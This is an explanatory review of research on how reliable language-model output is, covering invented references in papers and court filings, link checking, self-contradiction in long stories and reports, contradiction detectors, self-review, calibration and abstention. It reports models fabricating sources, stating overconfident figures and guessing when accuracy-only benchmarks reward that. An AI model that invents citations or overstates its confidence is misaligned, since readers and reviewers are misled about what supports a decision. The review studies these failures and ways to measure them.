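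Two of the ten were deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports. Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, cited 113 addresses per report, of which about 15 (13.3%) were apparently invented. OpenAI's agent cited 41 per report, of which between one and two (3.5%) were apparently invented. Rao and colleagues suspect that Google's agent combined patterns from addresses it had retrieved into new ones, but they could not inspect how it worked.

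The paper describes its rates as conservative, but some could be too high, because a page that once existed but was never archived would count as invented. All ten systems are also old by now. In a second test with newer models, medicine was among the worst fields. Of the addresses Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited in medicine, 17.4% were dead, compared with 4.0% in mathematics. Dead addresses include pages that had existed but gone offline.

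### How many invented references reach print

Authors can remove invented references before publishing, so the rate at which models produce them differs from the rate in published papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues carried out one of the largest counts of invented references in published work, examining 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints and working papers, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

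Zhao and colleagues searched for every cited title in two large databases. They used a language model to clean up the titles they did not find and remove non-academic sources, then searched Google Scholar for the rest. Some genuine references fail such a search because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, but the share that failed was fairly stable before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They therefore attributed the rise above that earlier level to language models. The method estimates how many references are invented but does not identify which ones.

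| Collection | Estimated share of references invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The widely quoted total of 146,932 invented references in 2025 is partly a projection, since the data end in August and the total assumes that the trend continued until December. Language models are the most likely cause of the rise, because fields with more signs of machine-written text also had more untraceable references, though the correlation was moderate (0.44).

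Most of the affected papers had only a few invented references among many genuine ones. arXiv's moderators rejected papers with invented references disproportionately often, but an estimated 78.8% of the invented references still got through. Zhao and colleagues compared bioRxiv preprints with their published journal versions and found that 85.3% of the untraceable references remained.

Smaller audits allow people to check each suspicious reference by hand. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) examined four high-performance computing conferences. They found no untraceable citations in the 2021 proceedings and 38 in the 2025 proceedings, spread over 13 of 353 papers. All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, and none of the papers disclosed using it for citations. Denny and colleagues examined the main American conference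 on computing education and confirmed three invented references in the 2025 papers and 17 in the 2026 papers, 2.3% of which contained at least one.

Denny and colleagues also summarise two audits in other fields. Sakai and colleagues found invented references in 20 papers at major computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 275 in 2025. Topaz and colleagues checked more than 125 million references in biomedical papers and reported a substantial increase in invented references between 2023 and early 2026.

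Invented sources also turn up in court filings, usually as cases that no court decided. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a public, crowd-sourced database of these incidents. It includes an incident only if someone noticed the false citation, a court put it on record and somebody reported it. The database can't be used to calculate how often AI-assisted filings contain invented cases, because nobody knows how many filings contain invented cases that went unnoticed or how many filings lawyers prepared with the help of AI. Its total can grow because lawyers file more invented cases, because judges and opponents check more carefully, or because more people know where to report them.

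### Why counts can rise while models improve

These rising counts seem to contradict Queen and Zou's retest, in which recent models rarely invented references. Bienz and colleagues had a similar experience. They tried informally to make ChatGPT 5 invent a whole reference and failed, although its citations still had wrong authors, extra words and invalid identifiers. But the number that reach print depends on more than how often models invent references:

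invented references in print = references that models write × share invented × share that nobody removes

If the share of references that AI systems invent falls from 50% to 5% while people ask for 20 times as many, the number of invented references in print doubles, provided that authors check no more carefully than before. Use of these systems has certainly grown. On arXiv, researchers whose papers contained apparently invented references nearly doubled their output, relative to comparable authors, from the years before 2023 to 2025. They also tended to have published less before, so they probably knew the literature less well and were less likely to notice an invented title.

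Many people also use older or cheaper models than the ones in the latest tests, and Naser's results suggest that those models still invent references fairly often. Publication adds a delay, since researchers may have used a 2024 model to draft an article that came out in August 2025. But invented references also became more common in preprints, which appear much faster than journal articles, so the delay can't explain the whole rise.

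Better detection can explain some of the growth in Charlotin's database, but it can't explain the trend that Zhao and colleagues found, because they applied the same method to papers from every year. Their method may even miss more invented references over time. It accepts a reference if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited a work with the same title, so an invented reference will pass once enough authors have copied it from one another.

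The two sets of findings are therefore compatible. Newer models can invent fewer references per request while references invented by earlier models accumulate in the published record. There is no sign yet that the numbers have peaked. The data of Zhao and colleagues stop in August 2025, but the audits by Denny and colleagues and by Topaz and colleagues run into 2026, and both report increases. None of the publication audits measured unsupported citations on a similar scale. In HalluHard, these remained common after searching removed most of the reference errors.

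### What automated checking can and cannot verify

A reference checker extracts the bibliography from a document, splits each entry into authors, title, year and journal, and searches for a matching record. A person then checks the entries without a match. Papers often have between 30 and more than 100 references, and the tool that Bienz and colleagues used left about five or ten per paper to check manually. It requires an exact match, so it flags many genuine references that contain small errors.

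Such a checker is a screening test like the hospital's, so its usefulness also depends on prevalence. Suppose that a checker flags every invented reference and 1.5% of genuine ones. Among 10,000 references with the rate estimated for arXiv, it would flag 39 invented references and about 149 genuine ones, so only one flag in five would be right. At the rate estimated for SSRN, more than half of the flags would be right. A flag is therefore a reason to look further, but does not by itself justify accusing an author.

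The databases also contain errors. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the publisher's records. In the largest group, 229 references, the reference printed in the paper was correct and the publisher's stored copy was wrong.

Some methods don't need a database. Naser found that titles suggested by only one of the ten models matched a real work 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for titles suggested by three or more. Repeating a request to a single model showed a similar pattern: 28.6% of the references that appeared once in three attempts matched a real work, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice. Invented details tend to vary from run to run, while well-known works recur. But a user who keeps only repeated references will lose genuine works that are obscure, and those may be the ones that matter for a specialised decision.

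Naser also trained a small program to detect invented references from their text alone, using clues such as short author lists and recent dates. It classified 79% of references correctly. However, its training labels came from the strict threshold, under which more than half of the references labelled invented were probably real, so it may have learned partly to recognise untidy references.

Rao and colleagues built a tool called urlhealth, which checks whether a web link works and, if not, whether the Wayback Machine has a copy. They let three models use it to correct their own citations on 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also give a higher figure for GPT-5.1, with 1.8% of its final links still classed as likely inventions. The tool could not classify between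 10 and 20% of the links, often because a site blocked automated visits. The smaller GPT-5-nano used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

A working link shows only that the page exists. A model that has to replace a dead link may pick a live page on the same subject that does not support the sentence. The fabricated source would then become an unsupported citation, which is harder to find. The experiment did not test whether this happened.

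Checking whether a source supports a claim requires a system that reads the source, like the judge in HalluHard. That judge agreed with people on content 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE, an older and widely used method that reads only search snippets. The judge is accurate enough to decide which claims a person should check first, but not to replace the person's check. The comparison also covered only ten answers in one field. Such systems can't read trial reports they can't access because of a paywall.

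The hospital manager could make the check easier by asking the model to quote the source sentence that contains each important figure, then searching the source for those words. The search would reveal a missing quotation in seconds. If the words are there, the reviewer still has to find out whom the trial tested, who paid for it and whether the memo has left out trials with worse results. The memo could also take a specificity of 95% from one trial and 85% from another, and a checker that examined each citation separately would approve both.

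## Contradictions the system does not notice in its own work

The hospital memo gives the test's specificity as 95% on page 2 and 85% on page 6. Suppose the manager has since learned that the prevalence is 10% and the sensitivity is 90%. A positive result is then right 67% of the time if the specificity is 95%, but only 40% if it is 85%, because at the lower specificity the test flags 1,350 healthy people out of every 10,000 screened instead of 450.

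A board that wants at least half of the test's positive results to be right should buy the test if page 2 is correct and decline it if page 6 is correct. The test meets that standard at any prevalence above about 5% if page 2 is correct, but only above about 14% if page 6 is. Each page's figure looks reasonable on its own. A reader who compares them can tell that at least one is wrong without checking the sources, but can't tell which one it is.

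### How a long output comes to contradict itself

When a model writes page 6, page 2 is usually still part of the text it uses to compute the next word, but the figure on page 2 is a few characters among thousands. If the nearby sentences describe a cheaper version of the test or an older group of patients, the model may be more likely to write 85% than to repeat the figure from page 2. In experiments by Laban and colleagues, models gave less weight to the middle of a conversation than to its first and last messages, and something similar could happen to the middle of a long document.

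After the model writes the figure 85%, no separate step compares it with the earlier figure. Some systems do revise a draft before showing it, but a complete check would compare every claim with every other claim. A document with n claims contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a memo with 60 claims contains 1,770. At ten seconds per pair, a person would need almost five hours to check them all. Doubling the number of claims to 120 raises the number of pairs to 7,140.

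Most pairs of claims concern unrelated things, so software can skip them. *LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues, 2025), a study of contradictions in legal documents, compared each sentence with at most the five sentences most similar to it. For 60 claims, this leaves no more than 300 pairs. The shortcut may miss a contradiction between sentences that are worded differently, such as "the specificity is 95%" and "three in twenty healthy people will get a false alarm".

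Some contradictions can't be found by comparing claims two at a time. A memo could state a prevalence of 10%, a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 95% and a 40% chance that a positive result is right. Any two of these claims can be true together, but somebody has to do the calculation to find that all four cannot.

### Contradictions in long stories

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models contradict themselves. Its benchmark, ConStory-Bench, has 2,000 prompts that ask for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. A checking program based on o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, searches each story for 19 kinds of consistency error, in five groups, and quotes both conflicting passages for each error it reports.

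| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Factual detail | A character's eyes are green in chapter 4 and brown in chapter 8 |
| Timeline and plot | A label dates a donation to 1983, but a character remembers it from the late 1970s |
| Character | A man claims never to have seen a woman he spent time with earlier |
| World and setting | One major spell exhausts a magician, but a character easily casts three |
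| Narration and style | The narrator switches from "I" to "he" within a scene |

The most common errors in the stories were in factual details and timelines. GPT-5 with reasoning did best, with about one detected error for every 11 stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote stories of almost the same length, about 9,000 words, and made roughly four times as many errors. GPT-4o made as few errors per story as GPT-5, but only because its stories averaged 1,241 words, far shorter than requested. Per 10,000 words, it made about six times as many errors as GPT-5. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

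The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to the length of the story. The number of pairs of statements grows faster, quadrupling when the length doubles, so the risk per pair must fall as stories get longer, probably because the statements in most of the extra pairs have nothing to do with each other. Someone who commissions a report twice as long can still expect about twice as many contradictions.

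Li and colleagues also recorded where the errors fell. For six of the seven kinds whose positions they give, the original fact appeared on average 20 to 24% of the way through the story, and the conflicting passage 34 to 49% of the way through. Their discussion puts most conflicts somewhat later, at 40 to 60%. The average gap was widest for errors about places and dates, at about 30% of the story, or 2,700 words in a 9,000-word story. Changes of narrator were the exception, with a gap of only about 5%. A reader who checks each page against the one before it would therefore catch a change of narrator but miss most conflicting dates.

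In two small Qwen models, next-word probabilities were 12% and 19% more spread out in passages with errors than in the stories as a whole. The researchers suggest that software could run a check whenever a model becomes this uncertain about the next word. That could help direct a limited number of checks, but a modest difference in averages does not show how many errors such a warning would catch.

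In a test on 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors, the checker found only 550, though still several times as many as two professional novelists found. About 88% of the errors it reported were real. If natural errors are as hard to find as planted ones, the true error rates are about 1.6 times the reported ones.

### Finding contradictions in a finished document

*Recall* and *precision* measure how well a checker works. Recall is the share of real contradictions that it finds, like the sensitivity of a screening test. Precision is the share of its reports that are right. Both matter, because a checker that flags every document has perfect recall but cannot distinguish documents that contain contradictions from those that don't.

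*Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) tested two older models on ContraDoc, a collection of 891 news articles, encyclopedia entries and stories averaging about 38 sentences. Of these documents, 449 contain a planted contradiction. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, October 2026) tested the much newer GPT-6 Sol on the same collection. The precision shown for GPT-6 Sol is calculated from its published error rates.

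| Model | Recall | Precision | Sound documents wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 64% | 40% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 62% | 70% | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69% | 84% | 13% |

GPT-6 Sol raised far fewer false alarms than GPT-4o but also missed more contradictions. The two studies used different prompts, and Liu and colleagues asked for a verdict without an explanation, so GPT-6 Sol might do better if it could reason before answering. Even so, it missed almost a third of the contradictions, and the documents were much shorter than most professional reports.

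About half of the documents in ContraDoc contain a contradiction, so precision is higher on it than it would be in many offices. If one report in ten contained a contradiction and GPT-6 Sol kept the same error rates, only about 37% of the reports it flagged would contain one.

A model can also correctly flag a document without finding the contradiction. When GPT-4o rightly judged that a document contradicted itself, it quoted the planted sentence only 70% of the time, so it both flagged the document and located the contradiction in 54% of cases. Tan and colleagues repeatedly deleted the sentences the model had quoted and asked again until it found nothing more. This raised the share to 63%, but the model listed more than six suspect sentences per document instead of about two. When a further request narrowed the list back to about two, the share fell to 57%.

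Legal documents add another problem, because one contract or policy can contradict another. Mantravadi and colleagues had language models write 50 documents for an invented aerospace company and plant contradictions in them. They then ran three detectors: a small model trained to label pairs of sentences as contradictory or compatible, GPT-4o, and a combination of the two that followed whichever was more confident when they disagreed. People judged which sentence pairs were real contradictions, looking at every pair that any detector had flagged as well as the planted ones.

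| Detector | Precision, same document | Recall, same document | Precision, two documents | Recall, two documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 37% | 82% | 16% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 76% | 32% | 88% |
| Combination | 90% | 90% | 66% | 77% |

These figures are not comparable with those for ContraDoc, because the detectors here judged preselected pairs of sentences. Contradictions that were neither planted nor flagged by a detector don't count against recall. The combination also made some surprising mistakes, such as missing the conflict between a sentence requiring all joint projects begun after 10 April 2024 to follow a certain framework and another exempting all of them from it.

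### From stories and planted errors to professional reports

Researchers plant contradictions so that they can count the ones a checker misses, not just the ones it reports. The missed cases are strong evidence of a weakness, since many planted contradictions are fairly blatant. *LegalWiz*, for example, instructed its models to contradict a specific, important statement directly and to avoid softening words such as "however" and "sometimes".

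But the measured detection rates depend heavily on how the contradictions were made. ContraDoc created some by adding a sentence and others by rewriting an existing one. A checking model from Perplexity, an AI search company, found 91% of the contradictions made by adding a sentence but only 32% of those made by rewriting one. Nobody knows which kind is more like the contradictions that models produce by accident, and none of these studies measured accidental contradictions in professional reports.

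Stories also differ from reports in where their facts come from. A novelist invents the facts, so a later passage can conflict only with earlier ones, and some apparent conflicts are deliberate twists. A report writer takes figures from outside sources, which may disagree. The hospital memo's two specificities could both be genuine results, one from people under 50 and the other from older people. If so, the memo should state which group each figure describes, and a checker that forced the figures to match would make it worse. ConStory-Bench is good evidence that longer texts contain more contradictions and that the conflicting passages are often far apart, but its error rates should not be applied to purchasing memos.

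### When a model agrees with itself

An obvious remedy is to have the model review its own work, but this can fail if the model applies different standards when writing and reviewing. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested for this in ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked each model to produce something with a particular property, then asked it whether the result had that property. In one of the 12 tests, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the new question.

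Agreement by chance is more likely on a yes-or-no question than on one with five options, so they adjusted the scores:

adjusted score = (C − p)/(1 − p)

where C is the share of cases in which the model agreed with itself and p is the share expected by chance. A model that agrees with itself 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions scores (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The average score was 0.89 when models wrote an example of a concept and then judged whether it was valid, but only 0.40 in the "none of the above" test. When models wrote a correct answer with incomplete reasoning, they recognised the reasoning as incomplete no more often than chance.

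Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more consistent models were more likely to repeat medical mistakes, although we might expect such models to be safer. They used a collection of mistakes that models had made in medical conversations and that doctors had confirmed, and measured how often each model repeated them. After allowing for the models' accuracy on medical exam questions, which averaged 90%, they estimated that a consistency score 0.2 higher went with about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

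Companies that build automated processes face what has been called the consistency dilemma. They want the reviewing step to apply the same standards as the writing step, because otherwise the review's objections are hard to interpret, but a model can also apply the same faulty standard twice. In questions about triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care), a typical mistake was to give broadly sensible advice without mentioning the symptoms that should send the patient to hospital. A model that considers such advice complete when writing it will probably consider it complete when reviewing it.

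This explanation goes beyond the data, because the study did not test whether the models caught their own medical mistakes. The link also holds only between models, since higher consistency on a topic within a single model did not predict more mistakes on that topic. With just ten models, the result could depend on a few of them, and it weakened considerably when the researchers left out the test of incomplete reasoning.

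Mancoridis and Hitzig partly acknowledge another possible explanation. In all four tests of reasoning, the consistent answer was "yes", so a model inclined to say yes to everything would score well without stable standards. If that inclination also made it approve bad advice, the study would have found a problem more with easy approval than with consistency. Either way, a model's approval of its own memo is weak evidence that the memo is right.

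### What a second model adds

A second model can catch a mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. Suppose two models judge the same 100 yes-or-no claims and each gets ten wrong. A reviewer checks only the claims on which they disagree.

| Errors the models share | First model's errors that the reviewer sees | Correct claims the reviewer checks needlessly | First model's errors that get through |
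|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In the first row, the errors overlap as much as they would by chance, since 10% of 10% is 1%. In the last row, the models agree on everything, so the reviewer has no reason to look at any of the ten errors. Both models are equally accurate in every row, so the hospital can't tell from the second model's accuracy how much it will help.

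Different models' errors overlap, and the amount of overlap depends on the task. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-6 Sol with the Perplexity model, which only picks a verdict and gives a probability for it. When the models looked for claims that conflicted with a supplied source, both were wrong on the same 4% of items. Given their separate error rates, unrelated errors would coincide on just under 3%. When the models looked for contradictions within a text, each was wrong on nearly a fifth of the items. Both were wrong on more than 10% of items, compared with the fewer than 4% expected if their errors were unrelated.

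Liu and colleagues built a chain of three inexpensive models, in which each passed its lowest-confidence items to the next. On conflicts with a source, the chain scored 2.0 percentage points higher than the best of the three models alone. On internal contradictions, none of the chains they tried beat the best model alone, and a majority vote did worse than that model because the two weaker ones could outvote it.

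Combining detectors worked better in *LegalWiz*, where it improved both precision and recall for contradictions within a document. The two detectors were very different kinds of model, and one raised far more false alarms than the other. A hospital that wants a second opinion should therefore prefer a model from another developer, ideally one that uses a different method or different evidence. It can measure how often both models miss the same errors by testing them on old memos whose errors it already knows. A second copy of the same model is a poor choice, particularly since Queen and Zou found that models' tendency to favour their own texts has grown stronger.

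### When self-correction works

Mancoridis and Hitzig describe the evidence on self-correction as mixed, and the study by Tan and colleagues shows why. Tan's team asked each model to review its verdict on a document and change it unless the model was very confident.

| Model | Contradictory documents found | Sound documents wrongly flagged | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first answer | 76% | 40% | 68% |
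| GPT-4o, after review | 67% | 14% | 77% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, first answer | 62% | 25% | 68% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, after review | 27% | 12% | 58% |

The review made GPT-4o considerably more accurate, with error rates close to those of GPT-6 Sol's single attempt, but it made Llama worse. Both models mostly withdrew accusations, but GPT-4o withdrew mainly false ones, while Llama withdrew more than half of its correct ones. Even GPT-4o's improvement would not suit someone who can tolerate false alarms but must not miss a contradiction.

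In another version, a model received only the sentences it had flagged and could clear the document by returning none of them. When this changed GPT-4o's verdict, the new verdict was right 47% of the time and wrong 53% of the time. On another set of documents, 65% of the changes were improvements, but that set had half as many contradictory documents and the same number of sound ones, so the review had fewer correct verdicts to overturn.

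A model is more likely to correct its own errors when it gets information it lacked while writing. When a tool built by Rao and colleagues flagged the dead links in models' work, the models replaced or removed nearly all of them. A programming agent can likewise run its code and read the error message. For the hospital memo, a calculator can show that 40% doesn't follow from a specificity of 95%. A request to "check your work" adds no such information, though it may still help by changing the task. GPT-4 recognised far more faulty questions when Ahn and colleagues asked it to look for a fault than when they asked for an answer. Asking the model to list every statement about specificity, with its page number, is therefore better than asking whether the memo is consistent.

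### Consistent and still false

If the manager points out the contradiction, the model can quickly remove it by changing 85% to 95% or the reverse. The memo will then pass any consistency check, but it will still be wrong if the model kept the wrong figure or if the trial found something else, such as 90%.

Repeated runs might not reveal the mistake, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues, in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these self-consistent errors and find that existing detection methods often miss them. Errors that vary from run to run become much rarer as models get larger, but self-consistent errors do not. As models improve, repetition and searches for contradictions may therefore miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

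The manager could prevent many contradictions by having the model put each important figure in a single table, with its source and the group of people it applies to, and copy the figure from there whenever it is used again. Checking 60 claims against a table of eight figures takes at most 480 comparisons, while comparing every pair of claims takes 1,770. A spreadsheet can calculate the other figures from those eight. Someone still has to check the trial report to see whether the specificity in the table is the one the trial measured.

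## Stated confidence and the decision not to answer

The hospital memo states 95% confidence in its recommendation. How useful that figure is to the board depends on both the model's calibration and its discrimination, and a model can be good at one but useless at the other.

Confidence also matters when a model can decline to answer or respond with "I don't know", which researchers call *abstention*. Abstention saves users a lot of checking if it happens whenever the model is likely to be wrong, but random abstention only reduces the number of answers.

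### How to score a confidence estimate

The most common measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. A tester sorts answers into groups with similar stated confidence, such as 70 to 80%, and compares each group's average confidence with its share of right answers:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total number of answers. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

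The *Brier score* looks at each answer separately:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

where sᵢ is the stated confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with 95% confidence contributes 0.90 to the sum, and one given with 60% confidence contributes 0.36. If an answer has a real chance p of being right and the model states s, the expected contribution is p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s². This is smallest when s equals p, so a model cannot expect to improve its score by exaggerating.

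The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It has a simpler interpretation than its name suggests. Pick one right and one wrong answer at random, and the AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s of right > s of wrong) + ½ P(s of right = s of wrong)

A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

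Suppose three models each make 100 claims, of which 80 are right. Model A states 80% confidence in every claim. Model B states 96% for 75 claims, of which 72 are right, and 32% for the other 25, of which 8 are right. Model C sorts its claims exactly as B does but states 99% for the first group and 90% for the second. A reviewer has time to check the 25 claims with the lowest confidence.

| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Errors the reviewer finds |
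|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 5 of 20, on average |
| B: 96% or 32% | 0 | 0.08 | 0.875 | 17 of 20 |
| C: 99% or 90% | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.875 | 17 of 20 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help the reviewer choose what to check. Model C is badly overconfident and has a slightly worse Brier score than Model A, but the reviewer can use its stated confidence to find most of the errors. The Brier score adds a penalty for poor calibration and subtracts a credit for separating right answers from wrong ones. For Model C, the penalty and credit almost cancel out.

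If the hospital has records of C's past claims, it can see that claims C gave 90% confidence were right 32% of the time, and relabel the scores to match. Relabelling can't fix A's scores, because they contain no information about which claims are wrong. The Princeton team therefore saw recent agents improve on calibration, the part of the problem that users could more easily have fixed themselves.

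Abstention depends on discrimination in the same way. If model B declines to make the 25 claims it is least confident about, 96% of the remaining claims are right. If model A declines to make 25 claims, it has to choose them at random, and 80% of the rest are still right.

Good calibration on average can conceal opposite errors in different groups of answers. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, examined a program that estimated how likely answers by the small model Qwen3-8B were to be right. For answers to computer security questions with estimates between 70 and 80%, the average estimate was 76.1%, and 74.7% were right. But only 50.0% of these answers were right when Qwen's intermediate steps included several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest, even though the average estimate was about 76%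 in both groups.

Correcting the estimates for the topic and for such features of the reasoning lowered the Brier score by 4.5 to 15.0% on four benchmarks. A user who sees only the final percentage can't make this correction. The hospital also shouldn't assume that a model with good overall calibration is well calibrated on screening tests.

### Where the percentage comes from

One way to get a confidence score is to multiply the probabilities with which the model picks each word, which gives the probability that it would write that exact answer. This works best when the answer is a single word or number. A recommendation can be worded in many ways, and the probability is split among them. If a model would write "buy the test" 40% of the time, "purchase it" 30% and "go ahead" 20%, it recommends buying 90% of the time, but no single wording scores above 40%. Some developers, including Anthropic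 for its Claude models, also hide these probabilities from users.

Anyone can use repeated sampling instead, asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Each reply sounds confident, but the disagreement between them shows that the model was guessing. Each additional sample takes more computation, and the method can't reveal errors that a model repeats every time.

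The easiest way to find out how confident a model is in its answer is to ask for a percentage. A model writing a memo produces "95%" the same way it produces the rest of the text, so the number may partly reflect what people usually write in such memos. Even so, stated confidence usually gives some information about whether the answer is right, and other self-ratings can give more.

Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, tested 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 38 kinds of task. After each answer, the models rated, from 1 to 10, their confidence and six other things, including how much effort the task took and how able they were to do it. For most models, effort or ability predicted failure better than confidence did. The best rating beat confidence by an average of 7 to 10 points of AUROC, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

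Choosing the best of seven ratings after seeing the results will always produce some gain. But effort and ability were repeatedly the best, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Effort was most useful on tasks that needed reasoning, while ability and confidence were most useful on tasks that needed recall. Averaging all seven ratings did worse than using confidence alone, because ratings such as pleasantness added mostly noise. The hospital manager could therefore ask which parts of the memo were hardest to work out, and have the reviewer start there.

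### Confidence in one answer and in the ability to solve the problem

A model that would solve a problem in seven attempts out of ten has a 70% chance of solving it. Any particular answer it has already written is either right or wrong, so the ideal confidence in that answer is 100% or 0%. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call agreement with the correctness of one answer response calibration, and agreement with the model's chance of success capability calibration. Their formula connects the two:

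capability Brier score = average response Brier score − average of a(1 − a)

where a is the chance that an attempt at a given question succeeds. If a is 0.7 and the model always states 70%, its average response Brier score is 0.21. The subtracted term is also 0.21, so its capability score is a perfect 0. Judged answer by answer, the same model looks mediocre, because it gives its good and bad attempts the same score.

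The difference matters most when a user can try again. A problem with a 70% chance of success per attempt has a 99% chance of at least one success in four independent attempts, but someone who sees one failure might give up on it. Yang and colleagues compared two ways of predicting Qwen3-8B's success on 500 mathematics problems. The first used the known result of one attempt, and the second used a small program trained to estimate the chance of success from the model's internal activity. For a single attempt, the two methods had similar squared errors, 0.054 and 0.047. For at least one success in 64 attempts, the error rose to 0.154 with the first method and fell to 0.013 with the second.

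A board reading a memo written with a model needs to know whether that memo is right, while an administrator deciding whether staff should use the model for such memos needs to know how often it succeeds at them. A statement such as "I am 95% confident" could refer to either the one memo or the model's success rate, so users have to ask for the one they want.

### Why scoring by accuracy alone rewards guessing

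A model that learns to predict text will produce some false statements even if every statement in the training text is true. Kalai and colleagues prove this by comparing writing with sorting. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and taken from the training text, and half of them random falsehoods. A language model can sort the pile by accepting every statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. If it sorts badly, it must be assigning too much probability to falsehoods, so it will sometimes write them. Under the paper's assumptions,

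share of false outputs ≥ roughly 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly

Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays are arbitrary, so a model can only get them from text that mentions them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This argument adapts an estimate by Alan Turing, using the facts that appear once to estimate how many never appeared. Similarly, if 20 of the last 100 birds on a birdwatcher's list were each the only one of its species seen, roughly one in five of the next birds will belong to a species not yet on the list.

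The result applies to models whose probabilities broadly match their training text. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no false statements, so later training could in principle remove these errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models hinders this.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions. A model is sure of 60 and right about all of them, and its best guess on each of the other 40 has a 25% chance of being right. It gets about 70 right and 30 wrong if it answers everything, or 60 right and none wrong if it abstains when unsure. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy will put the guessing version about ten points ahead. Guessing raises the expected score even when each guess is unlikely to be right, because any chance of a point is better than none. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine marked answers as right or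 wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version published in *Nature* in April 2026, gives an example from SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained more often and made far fewer errors.

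### What a wrong answer should cost

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to deduct points for wrong answers and tell the model how many. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −L. If an answer has a chance p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p)L

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means that p must exceed L/(1 + L). If we want a model to answer only when its chance of being right is above a threshold t, we set t = L/(1 + L) and solve for L:

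L = t/(1 − t)

| Answer only above | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0% (always guess) | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but the formula and the *Nature* version give 3. In the 100-question benchmark, a penalty of 1 lowers the guessing version's score to 40 and leaves the cautious version's score at 60.

The same calculation applies to a purchase. If a good screening test would be worth £50,000 to the hospital and a bad one would waste £200,000, a bad purchase loses four times what a good one gains, so the board should buy only if the chance of success is above 80%. A recommendation made with 70% confidence would be a reason to decline, even though the model rates the test as probably worthwhile.

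In the *Nature* study, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They tested each model with and without a simple precaution, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. When the questions stated no penalty for wrong answers, the precaution cut errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected it. When each question stated the penalty, every model scored higher with the precaution, whatever the penalty.

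That includes a penalty of zero, where the model never abstained. It instead chose the better of its two answers, so its gain there came from having a second attempt.

The four models did abstain more when the stated penalty was higher, but still not often enough. Without the precaution, all of them scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by abstaining every time. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers were right, although the instructions made clear that answering was worthwhile only above that level. This method reveals overconfidence without asking the models for percentages.

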